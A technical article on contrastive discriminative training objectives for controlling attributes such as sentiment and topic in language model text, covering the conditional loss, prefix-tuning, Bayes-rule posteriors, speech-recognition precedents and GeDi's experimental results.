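# Contrastive discriminative training objectives for controlling the attributes of language model text

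## Attribute control and plain conditional training

In natural language processing, controllable text generation means making a language model write text with a chosen property, such as a cheerful tone or a subject like sport. Contrastive discriminative training is a family of methods for doing this. The model learns from examples of the wanted property, as in ordinary training, and also learns to treat those same examples as unlikely when the request is for something else. The methods covered here date from 2020 onwards. Researchers tested the early ones mostly on GPT-2, a 2019 family of models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

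*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into content control and attribute control. Content control fixes concrete features of a text, such as length, format or a keyword that must appear. The contrastive methods belong to attribute control, which concerns more abstract qualities that no single word determines, such as sentiment, style, topic and safety.

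An attribute is the property being controlled, and its values are the settings it can take. Sentiment usually has two values, positive and negative. News topic has four in AG News, a standard collection of labelled articles: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. A request can also combine attributes. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, asked for all eight pairs of these sentiments and topics, such as negative text about business. Papers differ on whether "attribute" means the property or the value. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, call sentiment an "aspect" and positive an "attribute".

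### How a model scores a text

A language model treats a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text x with n tokens is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 to "The" as the first token, 0.02 to "film" after it and 0.005 to "shines" after that. The probability of the whole text is the product, 0.00001. Real texts run to hundreds of tokens and their products become very small, so in practice everyone works with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum of log probabilities. That sum is the log-likelihood of the text. It is about −11.5 here, and it is closer to zero for more likely texts.

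Longer texts have lower log-likelihoods simply because they are longer. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the tokens, then reversing the sign and undoing the logarithm:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/n) · log p(x) )

The perplexity of the three tokens above is about 46. On average, the model's uncertainty at each step was the same as if it had been choosing evenly among 46 tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it predicted every token with certainty.

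### The plain conditional loss

To make a model write to order, one adds the attribute value y as an input. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, call the result a class-conditional language model. The product keeps its form, except that y now appears in every factor:

p(x|y) = p(x₁ | y) · p(x₂ | x₁, y) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, y)

Training needs N texts, each with a label. Text xᵢ has nᵢ tokens and the label yᵢ, and the loss is

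L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) · log p(xᵢ | yᵢ)

Training changes the model's parameters to lower L, which raises the probability of each text under its own label. Dividing by nᵢ keeps long texts from dominating the loss. To generate text, one fixes y and samples one token at a time.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this loss is lowest when p(x|y) matches the distribution of texts labeled y. The model therefore learns to imitate every feature of those texts, not just the attribute.

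### Control codes and prefixes

The simplest way to supply y is to write it into the text. For *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters from scratch, the largest publicly released at the time. Its 140 GB of training text was split into chunks, each beginning with a control code that named the source. The codes required no manual labelling because they came from structure the text already had, such as the name of a discussion forum, a web address, or the star rating on an Amazon review. After training, the code "Reviews Rating: 5.0" with no further prompt produced praise for a hair product, and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. Dates in web addresses also affected the output. An invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister led to a story about George W. Bush when it contained 2007,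 and about Donald Trump when it contained 2018.

CTRL's control codes were fixed once training ended, and training took about two weeks on 256 of Google's TPU cores. Control codes now look old-fashioned, since a user can ask a current model for a negative review in ordinary language. The arithmetic is the same, though, with the written request in place of the control code y.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) freezes all the model's parameters and trains only a prefix, a short sequence of vectors placed before the text. Later tokens attend to these vectors as if they were "virtual tokens". A prefix can express more than a written code can, because its vectors need not match any real word and there is a set of them at every layer of the network. The loss is the same as before, but the number of trained parameters is only about 0.1% of the number in the model.

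Training only a small prefix matched training the whole of GPT-2 at turning tables of data into sentences. On news summaries with a different model, BART, the small prefix scored 35.05 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 37.25 for training the whole model. Updating the prefix directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated its vectors from a smaller set through an auxiliary network, which they discarded after training.

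Prefix-tuning used a prefix for each task, whereas Qian and colleagues used one for each attribute value, such as positive or negative. In their version of GPT-2, which has 345 million parameters and 24 layers, a prefix ten positions long has 491,520 parameters, or about 0.14% of the model. Training each prefix on the plain loss alone is the same as prefix-tuning, so it is the natural baseline for testing any term added to the loss.

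### Measuring control

In the usual test, the model writes several hundred texts for each attribute value and a separate classifier labels them. Attribute accuracy is the share of texts that receive the intended label. Krause and colleagues call this measure "label fidelity", Qian and colleagues call it "attribute relevance", and *DisCup* (2022) calls it "correctness". Lorandi and Belz average it over three classifiers and call it "control effectiveness".

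An accuracy score means little without a baseline. Random guessing gives 50% on sentiment and 25% on four topics, and a model with no control may favor one attribute. In the sentiment test of Qian and colleagues, plain GPT-2 wrote 56.2% positive text, so a method that reached 60% would have added only 3.8 percentage points. For combined attributes, the baseline also depends on the measure. A system at chance on both sentiment and topic has an average accuracy of 37.5% but gets both right only 12.5% of the time.

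The classifier should also learn from different texts than the generator, because two models trained on the same texts can pick up the same accidental cues and agree as a result. Krause and colleagues therefore split their training data in half. Qian and colleagues trained their sentiment prefixes on film reviews and their classifier on Yelp reviews of businesses.

An accuracy score depends partly on the classifier used to measure it. Lorandi and Belz tested three sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews with known labels and found accuracies from 85.7% to 95.17%. For text from the same system, GeDi, the measured success rate was 97.6% with one classifier and 81.0% with another. That gap is larger than many reported improvements, so comparisons within one paper, using the same classifier and prompts, are much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

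Human raters catch some of what a classifier misses, but their judgments are also noisy. Qian and colleagues showed crowd workers completions of the same prompt and asked which best fitted the target and which was best written. Three workers judged each of 100 comparisons per attribute. Their agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39 for sentiment and 0.30 for topic, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. When several completions fitted the target equally well, workers also tended to pick the better-written one, although they had been told to ignore quality when judging fit.

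A newer option is to prompt a large language model to act as the judge. Liang and colleagues list lower cost and less personal bias as advantages. The score presumably depends on the judge and the wording of its prompt, much as a classifier-based score depends on the classifier.

A model that only repeated the word "wonderful" would score well on accuracy, so researchers also measure fluency, most often by the perplexity of the generated text under a second model. Perplexity can mislead in either direction. Repetitive text gets a low perplexity because it is easy to predict. In Qian and colleagues' tests on news topics, GPT-2 with a written instruction had a perplexity of 15.36, while their own trained prefixes had 22.69, which is nominally worse. Raters nevertheless chose the prefixes' text as the best written in 54% of comparisons and the instructed model's in 29%, because the instructed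 model kept repeating itself.

Good text can also have very high perplexity. In Lorandi and Belz's sentiment test, the instruction-tuned model Falcon 40B had an average perplexity above 3,000, while the systems built on GPT-2 ranged from 17 to 129. Lorandi and Belz preferred SLOR, which subtracts from the log-likelihood the part that the rarity of individual words would explain. Falcon ranked in the middle by SLOR. The two measures ranked the older systems almost identically, with a correlation of −0.98 (negative because low perplexity is good and high SLOR is good). When the instruction-tuned models were included, the correlation was −0.07. Perplexity is probably acceptable for comparing GPT-2 systems with one another, but not for much else.

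Perplexity has a second use, easily confused with this one, which is to measure how well a trained model predicts human-written text it has not seen. This perplexity can get worse even when the text the model writes reads no worse.

### What the plain loss leaves out

For a positive film review x, the plain loss depends only on p(x | positive). Suppose two models both give a certain review a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰ under "positive". The first also gives it 10⁻²⁰⁰ under "negative", so the setting makes no difference for this text, while the second gives it 10⁻²²⁰. Both models have the same loss on this review.

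A model trained conditionally on positive and negative film reviews learns "film review" at least as readily as "positive". The negative reviews have their own terms in the loss, so a model that fitted both sets perfectly would reproduce every difference between them. But training stops well short of a perfect fit, and the loss falls whenever the next token becomes easier to predict. In a review of 200 tokens, perhaps a dozen express the verdict. The rest reflect actors, plots and the habits of people who post on film sites, and learning that material lowers the loss much more than learning the verdict does. Krause and colleagues found that models trained on film reviews tended to turn other prompts into film reviews. Attribute accuracy does not measure this problem, because a chapter of a novel that turns into praise for a film still counts as positive.

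Training prefixes separately isolates the attribute values more than CTRL does. CTRL's codes share one network trained on all the texts, whereas a positive prefix trained alone is trained without any negative texts. Li and Liang considered this separation useful when each user has their own prefix, because it keeps one user's data from contaminating another's. When the values are opposites, though, separate training wastes information, since, as Qian and colleagues point out, the plain loss teaches a prefix what to encourage but not what to discourage. This probably hurts most when the goal is to avoid something, such as insults. Krause and colleagues likewise criticize CTRL's codes as less useful for controlling what a model should not write.

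Some unwanted associations arise because an attribute happens to coincide with a topic in the training data. Liang and colleagues describe data in which the positive texts are about science and the negative ones about finance, so a model comes to treat science as part of being positive. Comparing the two sentiments could cancel out film talk, which is common to both, but it would, if anything, strengthen the link between science and positivity, because the science topic does separate the two sets in that example.

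Contrastive training keeps the plain loss, which raises p(x|y) for each text x under its own attribute value y, and adds a loss term that lowers the probability of the same text under the other values. A positive film review should then become more likely under a request for positive text and less likely under a request for negative text. Learning general film language that is equally likely under both requests does not reduce the added loss.

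## How the discriminative term works

A class-conditional model can score the same text under each attribute value, and Bayes' rule converts those scores into a probability for each value. The discriminative term penalises the model for assigning low probability to the correct values of the labelled training texts. It requires no second network or extra data.

### From likelihoods to a classifier

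Let p(y) be the share of all texts that have value y, known as the prior. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular text x has that value:

p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y) / Σ_y′ p(y′) · p(x|y′)

The sum runs over every value, including y itself. The result, p(y|x), is the posterior. For a text with the label y, the discriminative term is the negative logarithm of the posterior:

L_d = −log [ p(y) · p(x|y) / Σ_y′ p(y′) · p(x|y′) ]

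The discriminative term is zero when the correct attribute value has a posterior probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If all the values are equally common, the priors cancel. Qian and colleagues assume equal priors, while Krause and colleagues let the model learn a bias for each value in place of the log prior.

Splitting the logarithm shows how the term relates to plain training:

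L_d = −log p(x|y) + log Σ_y′ p(y′) · p(x|y′) − log p(y)

In L_d, −log p(x|y) is the plain loss on this text before any division by length. The sum is the text's average probability across all the values, and the plain loss does not include it. Because the prior is constant, L_d falls only when the text becomes more likely under its own value relative to that average.

### Where the pressure falls

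The gradient of a loss measures how much the loss changes when some quantity changes slightly, and training moves in the opposite direction. Here the useful quantities are the log-likelihoods of the text under each value. The derivative of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, with respect to one exponent, is that exponential's share of the sum. In L_d the share is the posterior, so

∂L_d / ∂ log p(x|y) = −(1 − p(y|x))

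∂L_d / ∂ log p(x|y′) = +p(y′|x), for each other value y′

Training on the discriminative term raises the text's log-likelihood under the correct attribute value, with a gradient weight of one minus that value's posterior probability. It also lowers the log-likelihood under each wrong value, with a weight equal to that value's posterior probability. The weights on the wrong values therefore sum to the weight on the correct value.

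With equal priors, a football report might have a log-likelihood of −40 under "football", −41 under "rugby" and −50 under "chemistry". The posteriors depend only on the differences between these scores, so one can add 40 to each before exponentiating. The results are 1, 0.368 and 0.000045, and dividing each by their sum gives the posteriors. In the table, a plus sign means that training raises the log-likelihood.

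| Value | Log-likelihood | Posterior | Push from the plain loss | Push from L_d | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | −40 | 0.731 | +1 | +0.269 | +0.854 |
| Rugby | −41 | 0.269 | 0 | −0.269 | −0.054 |
| Chemistry | −50 | 0.00003 | 0 | −0.00003 | −0.000007 |

Plain training would raise the report's probability given the topic football and leave its probability given rugby or chemistry alone. The discriminative term also lowers the other two probabilities. Almost all of this downward push falls on rugby, because the report already has a very low probability given chemistry. The term therefore acts mainly on topics that are easy to confuse, without anyone having to specify them.

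The last column uses Qian and colleagues' weights, 0.8 for the plain loss and 0.2 for L_d. With these weights, the upward push on the right value always lies between 0.8 and 1.0, however confusable the text is. The term therefore makes little difference to how strongly the model trains on football reports as football. It has a larger effect on rugby, which goes from no push to a downward push of up to 0.2.

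These forces act on whole texts. A log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so lowering a text's likelihood under rugby pushes down "the" as much as "goalkeeper". But the training data also contains real rugby reports, which often use "the", so the plain loss on those reports pushes its probability back up. Rugby reports seldom mention goalkeepers, so little offsets the push on "goalkeeper". Over many texts, the net effect should fall mostly on the words that distinguish the values.

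How the forces change the parameters depends on the model. When each value has its own prefix, changing the rugby prefix affects only the likelihoods under rugby. When the values share one network, as in CTRL, many parameter changes move all the likelihoods together. Raising all three scores in the table by the same amount would leave L_d unchanged, so the term has no gradient in that direction.

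The derivation also assumes that each text has exactly one value of the attribute. This assumption suits positive and negative sentiment fairly well but topics less well. A report on a chemicals company's finances, for example, belongs to both business and science, but the term will still lower the probability of whichever label the annotators did not choose.

### Mutual information and speech recognition

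Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. If N values are equally common, a reader who has not seen the text has an uncertainty of log N about its value. The average of L_d is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains after reading, so

I(text; value) ≥ log N − average L_d

Minimising the discriminative term thus maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between texts and their values. For the football report alone, the right-hand side is log 3 − 0.313, or about 0.785 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) out of a possible 1.099. The bound cannot exceed log N, because L_d cannot go below zero. *ENIGMA* (2025), a method for training language models to reason and to follow written principles, uses a similar bound and notes the same limit. The bound is usually called InfoNCE in that literature.

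Speech researchers reached the idea decades earlier. In *Maximum mutual information estimation of hidden Markov model parameters for speech recognition*, Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1986) set a recogniser's parameters to maximise the mutual information between a recording and the words spoken in it. They compared this with maximum likelihood estimation, the counterpart of plain conditional training. The recording corresponds to x and the word sequence to y.

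Speech recognition has far more competing "values" than text control, since any word sequence might have been spoken. In *Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition*, Woodland and Povey approximated the denominator with lattices, which are compact records of the word sequences that an existing recogniser scored as plausible. The football example suggests why this can work, since leaving chemistry out of the sum would have changed the posteriors by less than one part in ten thousand. They trained on 265 hours of telephone speech for a March 2000 evaluation and cut the word error rate on one test set from 44.4% to 41.8%.

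### Text length

Suppose that each token of a 100-token football report is, on average, 0.05 nats more likely under football than under rugby, a difference of about 5% per token. Over the whole report this adds up to 5 nats, so the posterior for football is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993. The remaining push is one minus the posterior, or 0.007, so the term has almost no effect, which is called saturation. In a 20-token report with the same difference per token, the total is 1 nat, the posterior is 0.731 and the push is 0.269.

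Saturation would be harmless if the model's likelihoods were accurate, because a posterior of 0.993 would mean that the report was almost certainly about football. But small errors also add up over 100 tokens. The football prefix might have learned the house style of match reports slightly better than the rugby prefix has. That alone could supply 5 nats, and the term would then stop affecting training before the model had learned much about the sport. The requested text may also be much shorter than the training texts. A single sentence has perhaps 20 tokens, and a 5% difference per token gives weak control over that length.

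Krause and colleagues divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens n and multiply it by a scale α, which the model learns:

p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)^(α/n) / Σ_y′ p(y′) · p(x|y′)^(α/n)

With α = 1, dividing by length lowers the posterior for the 100-token report from 0.993 to 0.512, so the term still affects training. A learned α can reverse this drop. At α = 100, the posterior is 0.993 again, but now for a report of any length with the same gap per token. Whatever the value of α, the division treats long and short texts alike, while α sets how quickly the term saturates. Krause and colleagues found that dividing by length made generation more robust when texts varied in length. Qian and colleagues use the undivided sum, so long texts probably contribute little to their discriminative term once the prefixes have begun to separate.

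Woodland and Povey had a related problem with overconfident posteriors in speech recognition. Recognisers combine a score for the sound with a score for the word sequence, and the two need rebalancing because the sound model's likelihoods are too extreme. Magnifying the word score and shrinking the sound score both give the same best guess, but shrinking the sound score spreads the posterior over more competitors. With 18 hours of training speech, two rounds of discriminative training lowered the word error rate from 50.6% to 49.9% when the sound scores were shrunk, but raised it to 51.3% when the word scores were magnified. The differences are small, but they suggest that the sharpness of the posterior can determine whether the discriminative term helps.

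### Why the term needs the plain loss

Subtracting 1,000 from every log-likelihood in the football example gives −1,040, −1,041 and −1,050, and leaves the posteriors and L_d unchanged. But the model now assigns an ordinary football report an extremely low probability under every topic. Probabilities over all possible texts must sum to one, so the probability that real reports lose must go to other strings of tokens, and L_d does not determine which ones.

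More generally, multiplying every p(x|y) by a factor g(x) that depends only on the text leaves the posterior unchanged, because g(x) cancels. A factor that depends only on the attribute value does not cancel, but it acts as a class bias, which an adjustment to the prior can offset. Fluency is mostly a factor like g(x). Good grammar makes a sentence more likely whether the topic is football, rugby or chemistry, so L_d does not penalize the model for losing it.

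Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, explains this by describing the discriminative approach as a different model with two independent sets of parameters. One set determines p(y|x), the probability of the label given the text, and the other determines p(x), the probability of the text itself. Training on L_d fits only the label parameters. This is fine for a classifier, which never needs p(x), but it is a serious problem for text generation because no loss has fitted the parameters that generate the text.

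*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, by Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), introduces SAMI, a method that replaces attribute values with constitutions, which are short lists of written principles such as instructions to be helpful or harmless. The model answers the same query under different constitutions, and training ties each answer more closely to the constitution that produced it. SAMI has no plain loss, and Fränken and colleagues found that training for too long could make the model forget what it had learned and produce "gibberish".

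They avoided this by stopping early. In the dialogue experiment, the final version of Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, was only six gradient steps away from the original. GPT-4 preferred the final version's answers to the original's on 66% of helpfulness queries and 77% of harmlessness queries. A contrastive loss can therefore work without the plain loss if something else keeps the model close to a good starting point. The gibberish is what we would expect from the cancellation of g(x), though it may have other causes too, since SAMI's loss also compares different answers with one another.

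### When the term adds anything

With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match every p(x|y) exactly, plain training would learn the correct likelihoods and the discriminative term would be redundant. Correct likelihoods and priors give correct posteriors by Bayes' rule, and correct posteriors already minimise the average L_d. Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, conclude that any benefit from discriminative training must come from a mismatch between the model and the true distribution of the data.

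In text control, there is often a substantial mismatch between the model and the data. A prefix of half a million parameters in front of a frozen GPT-2 cannot reproduce the distribution of positive film reviews, so training can only approximate it. The plain loss favours the approximation that predicts the most tokens well, and the discriminative term shifts the choice towards one that separates the attribute values. If training finds the true minimum in both cases, a hybrid objective cannot reach a lower plain loss on the training texts than plain training does, and it will usually end up somewhat higher. Some increase in perplexity on human-written text is to be expected.

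Bishop and Lasserre illustrate the trade-off with points on a plane. Each of two classes forms a cloud stretched horizontally, but the model can represent only round clouds. They supplied 200 points per class but labelled only two in each. Purely generative training, the counterpart of the plain loss, put so much weight on fitting the clouds that the boundary between the classes came out at right angles to the correct one. Purely discriminative training used only the four labelled points and made no use of the shape of the clouds. Settings between these two extremes classified the points best.

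The speech experiments also fit this account, because discriminative training helped less flexible models more. Woodland and Povey represented speech sounds with mixtures of bell curves and varied the number of curves per mixture. With 18 hours of training speech, discriminative training lowered the word error rate by 0.7 percentage points for the model with twelve curves per mixture and by 1.9 points for the model with six. The smaller model ended with a slightly lower error rate than the larger one, at 49.6% against 49.9%.

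When training data is limited, the plain loss is less reliable, so the discriminative term can help more, but it also overfits more easily. In the twelve-curve experiment, one round of discriminative training cut the error rate on the training recordings from 24.6% to 16.8%, but the rate on test recordings fell only from 50.6% to 50.2%. With 68 hours of speech and a model with more sound categories, the improvement on the same test set grew to 2.3 points.

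*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) is the classic account of how the amount of training data affects the two kinds of classifier. Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier, with logistic regression, which draws the same kind of boundary but learns it discriminatively. Given enough data, logistic regression has an error at least as low. But it may need a number of examples proportional to the number of input features, whereas naive Bayes can come close to its own, higher error after a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The generative classifier can therefore do better on small datasets and the discriminative one on large datasets. Xue and Titterington later used simulations and experiments to question how reliable this pattern is, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*.

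The pattern reappears in transformers, but only in the larger ones. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers from scratch on nine benchmarks, with training sets from 128 examples upwards. With twelve layers, the generative models beat a discriminative encoder when data was scarce. With one layer, every method was close to random guessing on small datasets, and the encoder did best on large ones. The models differed in architecture as well as loss, and Kasa and colleagues did not include hybrids, so the result is only indirect evidence about adding L_d to a language model. It still gives a reason to keep most of the weight on the plain loss when there are few labelled texts.

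In *Discriminatively trained markov model for sequence classification*, Yakhnenko, Silvescu and Honavar (2005) trained Markov models, which predict each symbol from the few before it, to maximise p(y|x). These models classified texts and proteins better than their generative counterparts. This approach is close to the present method but uses a much simpler language model. Bishop and Lasserre credit Yakhnenko and colleagues with a weighted sum of the generative and discriminative objectives, and the hybrid objective for text has the same form.

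Bishop and Lasserre object that the weighted sum does not follow from any well-defined probabilistic model. Their alternative keeps Minka's two sets of parameters and links them with adjustable strength. *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models* (Lasserre, Bishop and Minka, 2006) applied this approach to object recognition in images and also found the best results between the two extremes when labels were scarce. Work on text control has kept the weighted sum. In practice, the objection means that theory does not supply the right weights, so researchers have to find them by trial.

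All of this earlier work judged models by how well they classified. Bishop and Lasserre valued the generative part mainly because it could learn from unlabelled data. A text generator needs the generative part to write at all, and the best balance for classification may well be wrong for writing.

### Better classification and better writing

L_d is computed on the training texts, but users see texts sampled from the model. Suppose that training lowers the football report's log-likelihood under rugby from −41 to −43 and changes nothing else. The posterior for football rises from 0.731 to 0.953, and L_d falls from 0.313 to 0.049. The classifier is much better, but the model is exactly as likely as before to produce this report when asked for football.

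A request for rugby is less likely to produce the football text, but this has little direct effect because the probability was already e⁻⁴¹, or about one in 10¹⁸. The change matters mainly through its effect on texts that were never in the training set. If the rugby prefix becomes less likely to produce writing about football in general, control improves. If it only becomes less likely to reproduce a quirk of the football data, such as the way one newspaper prints scores, the classifier improves by the same amount but control does not.

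Classifying a text is also easier than writing one. A single mention of a goalkeeper may be enough to identify a report as being about football. After that, the discriminative term provides little further training signal, but the model still has to get hundreds of other choices right to write a convincing report.

For a fixed set of labelled texts, the mutual information between text and label is a property of the data, so training doesn't change it. Lowering L_d only brings the model's bound closer to it. In SAMI, the model writes new answers after each round of training, so the mutual information between constitutions and answers can rise as the model improves. This only works if the model already follows the constitutions a little. Training on human-labelled texts doesn't require this, because annotators have already linked each text to a value.

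### Contrast across values and contrast across texts

Everything so far compares one text under several values (contrast across values). Many other training methods keep the request fixed and compare several texts (contrast across texts). The log-likelihoods below, for a short football report and a longer rugby report, show the difference.

| Text | Under "football" | Under "rugby" |
|---|---|---|
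| Short football report | −40 | −41 |
| Long rugby report | −62 | −60 |

Contrast across values compares the scores within each row. The football report is 1 nat more likely under football and the rugby report is 2 nats more likely under rugby, so the model classifies both correctly, with posteriors of 0.731 and 0.881. The length of the rugby report lowers both scores in its row, so its effect cancels.

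Contrast across texts compares the scores within each column. Under "rugby", the rugby report should score better than the football report, but it scores 19 nats worse because it is longer. A loss built directly on these scores would produce a nearly maximal gradient to correct an error that doesn't exist. One remedy is to compare each score with the text's average probability across the two values. After that correction, the rugby report scores 1.19 nats better than the football report, and its share is 0.77.

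SAMI combines the two kinds of contrast and gives them equal weight. Fränken and colleagues call them "contrast over constitutions" and "contrast over responses". Their derivation of the contrast over responses assumes that all sampled answers to a query have the same average probability across constitutions. Answers of different lengths generally break that assumption, which may partly explain the length bias they report.

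Preference objectives, which make a preferred response more likely than a rejected one, also rely on contrast across texts. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), compares each response's likelihood with its likelihood under a frozen copy of the starting model, which removes much of the effect of length and rare words. *InfoPO* (2025) shows that DPO can also be read as maximising a lower bound on mutual information, so the two kinds of contrast have a common theoretical basis. Contrast across texts requires at least two texts for the same request and some basis for preferring one, whereas contrast across values requires only labelled texts, because each text serves as the negative example for every value it does not have.

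### Computing cost

Plain conditional training runs each text through the model once. The discriminative term needs a separate forward pass for every attribute value, because each value changes the probability of every token. Two sentiments require two passes per text and fourteen topics require fourteen, and training must also backpropagate through all of them. To avoid this growth, Krause and colleagues replaced the choice among many topics with a yes-or-no question about one topic.

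The computation grows even faster when a method compares every value with every text. *ENIGMA* at first scored each principle against each response to a question, and a training step took about ten times as long as one with reinforcement learning alone. Drawing the comparisons from examples already in the same training batch reduced this to 1.0 to 1.2 times as long. The effect of this change on the trained model is still unknown.

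A trainer could instead score only the closest competitors, as speech recognition does with lattices, because the discriminative term has almost no effect on distant values. However, it is hard to know which values are close before scoring them. Whichever method is used, the extra passes can be limited to training, so a model trained with the discriminative term can write under a single value as fast as one trained without it.

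## GeDi: training a conditional model to classify as well as generate

GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", is a 2020 system built on GPT-2 that contrasts attribute values during both training and generation. In training, a discriminative term in the loss trains a class-conditional model to distinguish the values. In generation, that model scores every possible next word under two opposing values, and the difference steers a second, larger model. Either contrast can be used without the other, so a good result for GeDi as a whole does not by itself show that the discriminative term helps.

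GeDi's training method was originally its main selling point. Salesforce's patent on the system, *Generative-discriminative language modeling for controllable text generation*, stems from a June 2020 provisional application titled "Controllable Language Generation Using Hybrid Generative Discriminative Training". The preprint released that autumn compared models trained with and without the discriminative loss term, but the 2021 conference paper no longer included the term.

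### The hybrid objective

Krause and colleagues started from a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters and fine-tuned all of it, with a control code for each attribute value. Their loss is a weighted sum of the plain conditional loss L_g and the discriminative term L_d:

L = λ · L_g + (1 − λ) · L_d

Setting λ = 1 gives plain conditional training, and lowering λ puts more weight on classification. Most of the comparisons below use λ = 0.6, and those on news topics use 0.8. To compute the posterior in L_d for a text of n tokens, GeDi multiplies each log-likelihood by α/n, where α is a learned scale, and adds a learned bias for each attribute value.

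In a blog post about the system, Krause and colleagues give the example "It was amazing, I loved it!", with an average negative log-likelihood per token of 2.4 under the positive code and 2.9 under the negative one. With equal biases, the posterior probability of the positive code is 0.62 at α = 1 and 0.993 at α = 10. The biases let the model correct for a code that is more common than the others, or that assigns slightly higher likelihood to every text.

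The learned scale α also makes λ harder to interpret. If λ = 0.6 and a text is equally likely under two attribute values, the plain loss pushes the text's log-likelihood under the right value up with a weight of 0.6/n. The discriminative term pushes its log-likelihood under the wrong value down with a weight of (1 − λ) · α · 0.5/n, which is 0.2/n when α = 1 and 2/n when α = 10. The balance between the two losses therefore depends on α as well as λ, so a λ of 0.6 doesn't give the plain loss 60% of the influence on training, and the same λ can have different effects in two training runs.

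### Steering a larger model

The trained model can write text itself, like CTRL. GeDi's other use for it is as a guide for a model that has had no attribute training at all, usually the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. At each step the guide runs twice on the text so far, once with the wanted code and once with the opposite code. Bayes' rule then gives every candidate next token a probability of belonging to a text with the wanted value. Krause and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for the sentence "The party was …", continued by a guide trained on film reviews:

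| Next word | Probability under "positive" | Probability under "negative" | Posterior for positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| awful | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| okay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

If the guide wrote the sentence itself, "cinematic" would be the most likely of these words under either code, because fine-tuning on film reviews has made film vocabulary more likely. As a classifier it is neutral about "cinematic", and the larger model, which knows that parties are seldom cinematic, decides. The combined probability of each token is

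p_w(x_t | x_<t, y) ∝ p_LM(x_t | x_<t) · p(y | x_1 … x_t)^ω

where p_LM is the larger model's own probability, x_<t is the text before position t, and ω sets the strength of the steering.

Long texts cause the same saturation here as in training, so GeDi again divides the guide's log-likelihoods by the length, in this case the current length t. As a side effect, the guide has less influence on word choice later in the text. Suppose the text so far is evenly balanced and one candidate word favours positive by 2 nats. With ω = 30, the setting for sentiment in the published version, that word gains a factor of about 17 over a neutral word at the tenth token, but only about 1.35 at the hundredth.

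A second rule, a filter, doesn't weaken in this way. It ranks the candidates by posterior, keeps the smallest top group that holds a set share of the combined probability (30% for sentiment), and gives the rest a probability of zero. Dividing by length doesn't change the ranking, which may be why, for sentiment, the filter alone reached 95% attribute accuracy and the weighting alone 86%, at nearly equal perplexity. For toxicity, the weighting alone did better than the filter alone, with 13% of texts toxic compared with 24%. Using both lowered the share to 8%.

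Two extra passes through a small model take little computation compared with one pass through a large one. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token with guidance and 0.060 without it. PPLM, an earlier method that uses a classifier's gradients to adjust the large model's internal activations, took 3.116 seconds per token. An ordinary classifier with a single output would need a separate pass for every word in the vocabulary.

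### What the term changed when the model wrote directly

The cleanest test of the discriminative term has the conditional model generate text itself instead of guiding another model. One such test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The model had to write a second sentence with the requested relation. Krause and colleagues report that, on entailment and contradiction, human raters agreed with the requested label for 75.3% of sentences after plain training and 81.8% after hybrid training. Perplexity rose as λ fell, as expected when the plain loss gets less weight. The writing doesn't seem to have become noticeably worse, since Salesforce describes the linguistic acceptability of the samples as unchanged.

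For sentiment, Krause and colleagues trained the model on film reviews and then had it continue the openings of book chapters. Crowd workers rated the results from 1 to 5 for positivity and for resemblance to a book, and judged whether each text looked like a film review. The experiment crossed two kinds of training with two ways of generating, so readers can see the effect of each contrast separately. Where a cell below has two figures, the first is for positive requests and the second for negative ones.

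| Text from | Training | Positivity | Difference | Book-likeness | Resembles a film review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional model directly | Plain (λ = 1) | 3.13 / 2.50 | 0.63 | 2.86 / 2.84 | 55% / 63% |
| Conditional model directly | Hybrid (λ = 0.6) | 3.36 / 2.15 | 1.21 | 2.92 / 2.68 | 61% / 65% |
| GPT-2 with guide | Plain (λ = 1) | 3.85 / 1.85 | 2.00 | 4.11 / 3.62 | 2% / 16% |
| GPT-2 with guide | Hybrid (λ = 0.6) | 3.65 / 1.98 | 1.67 | 4.19 / 4.02 | 2% / 7% |

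In direct generation, hybrid training strengthened control in both directions and nearly doubled the difference between outputs for positive and negative requests. It did not reduce the drift into film reviews, which if anything got slightly worse. This fits the mathematics, since text about film that is equally likely under both control codes cancels out of the posterior.

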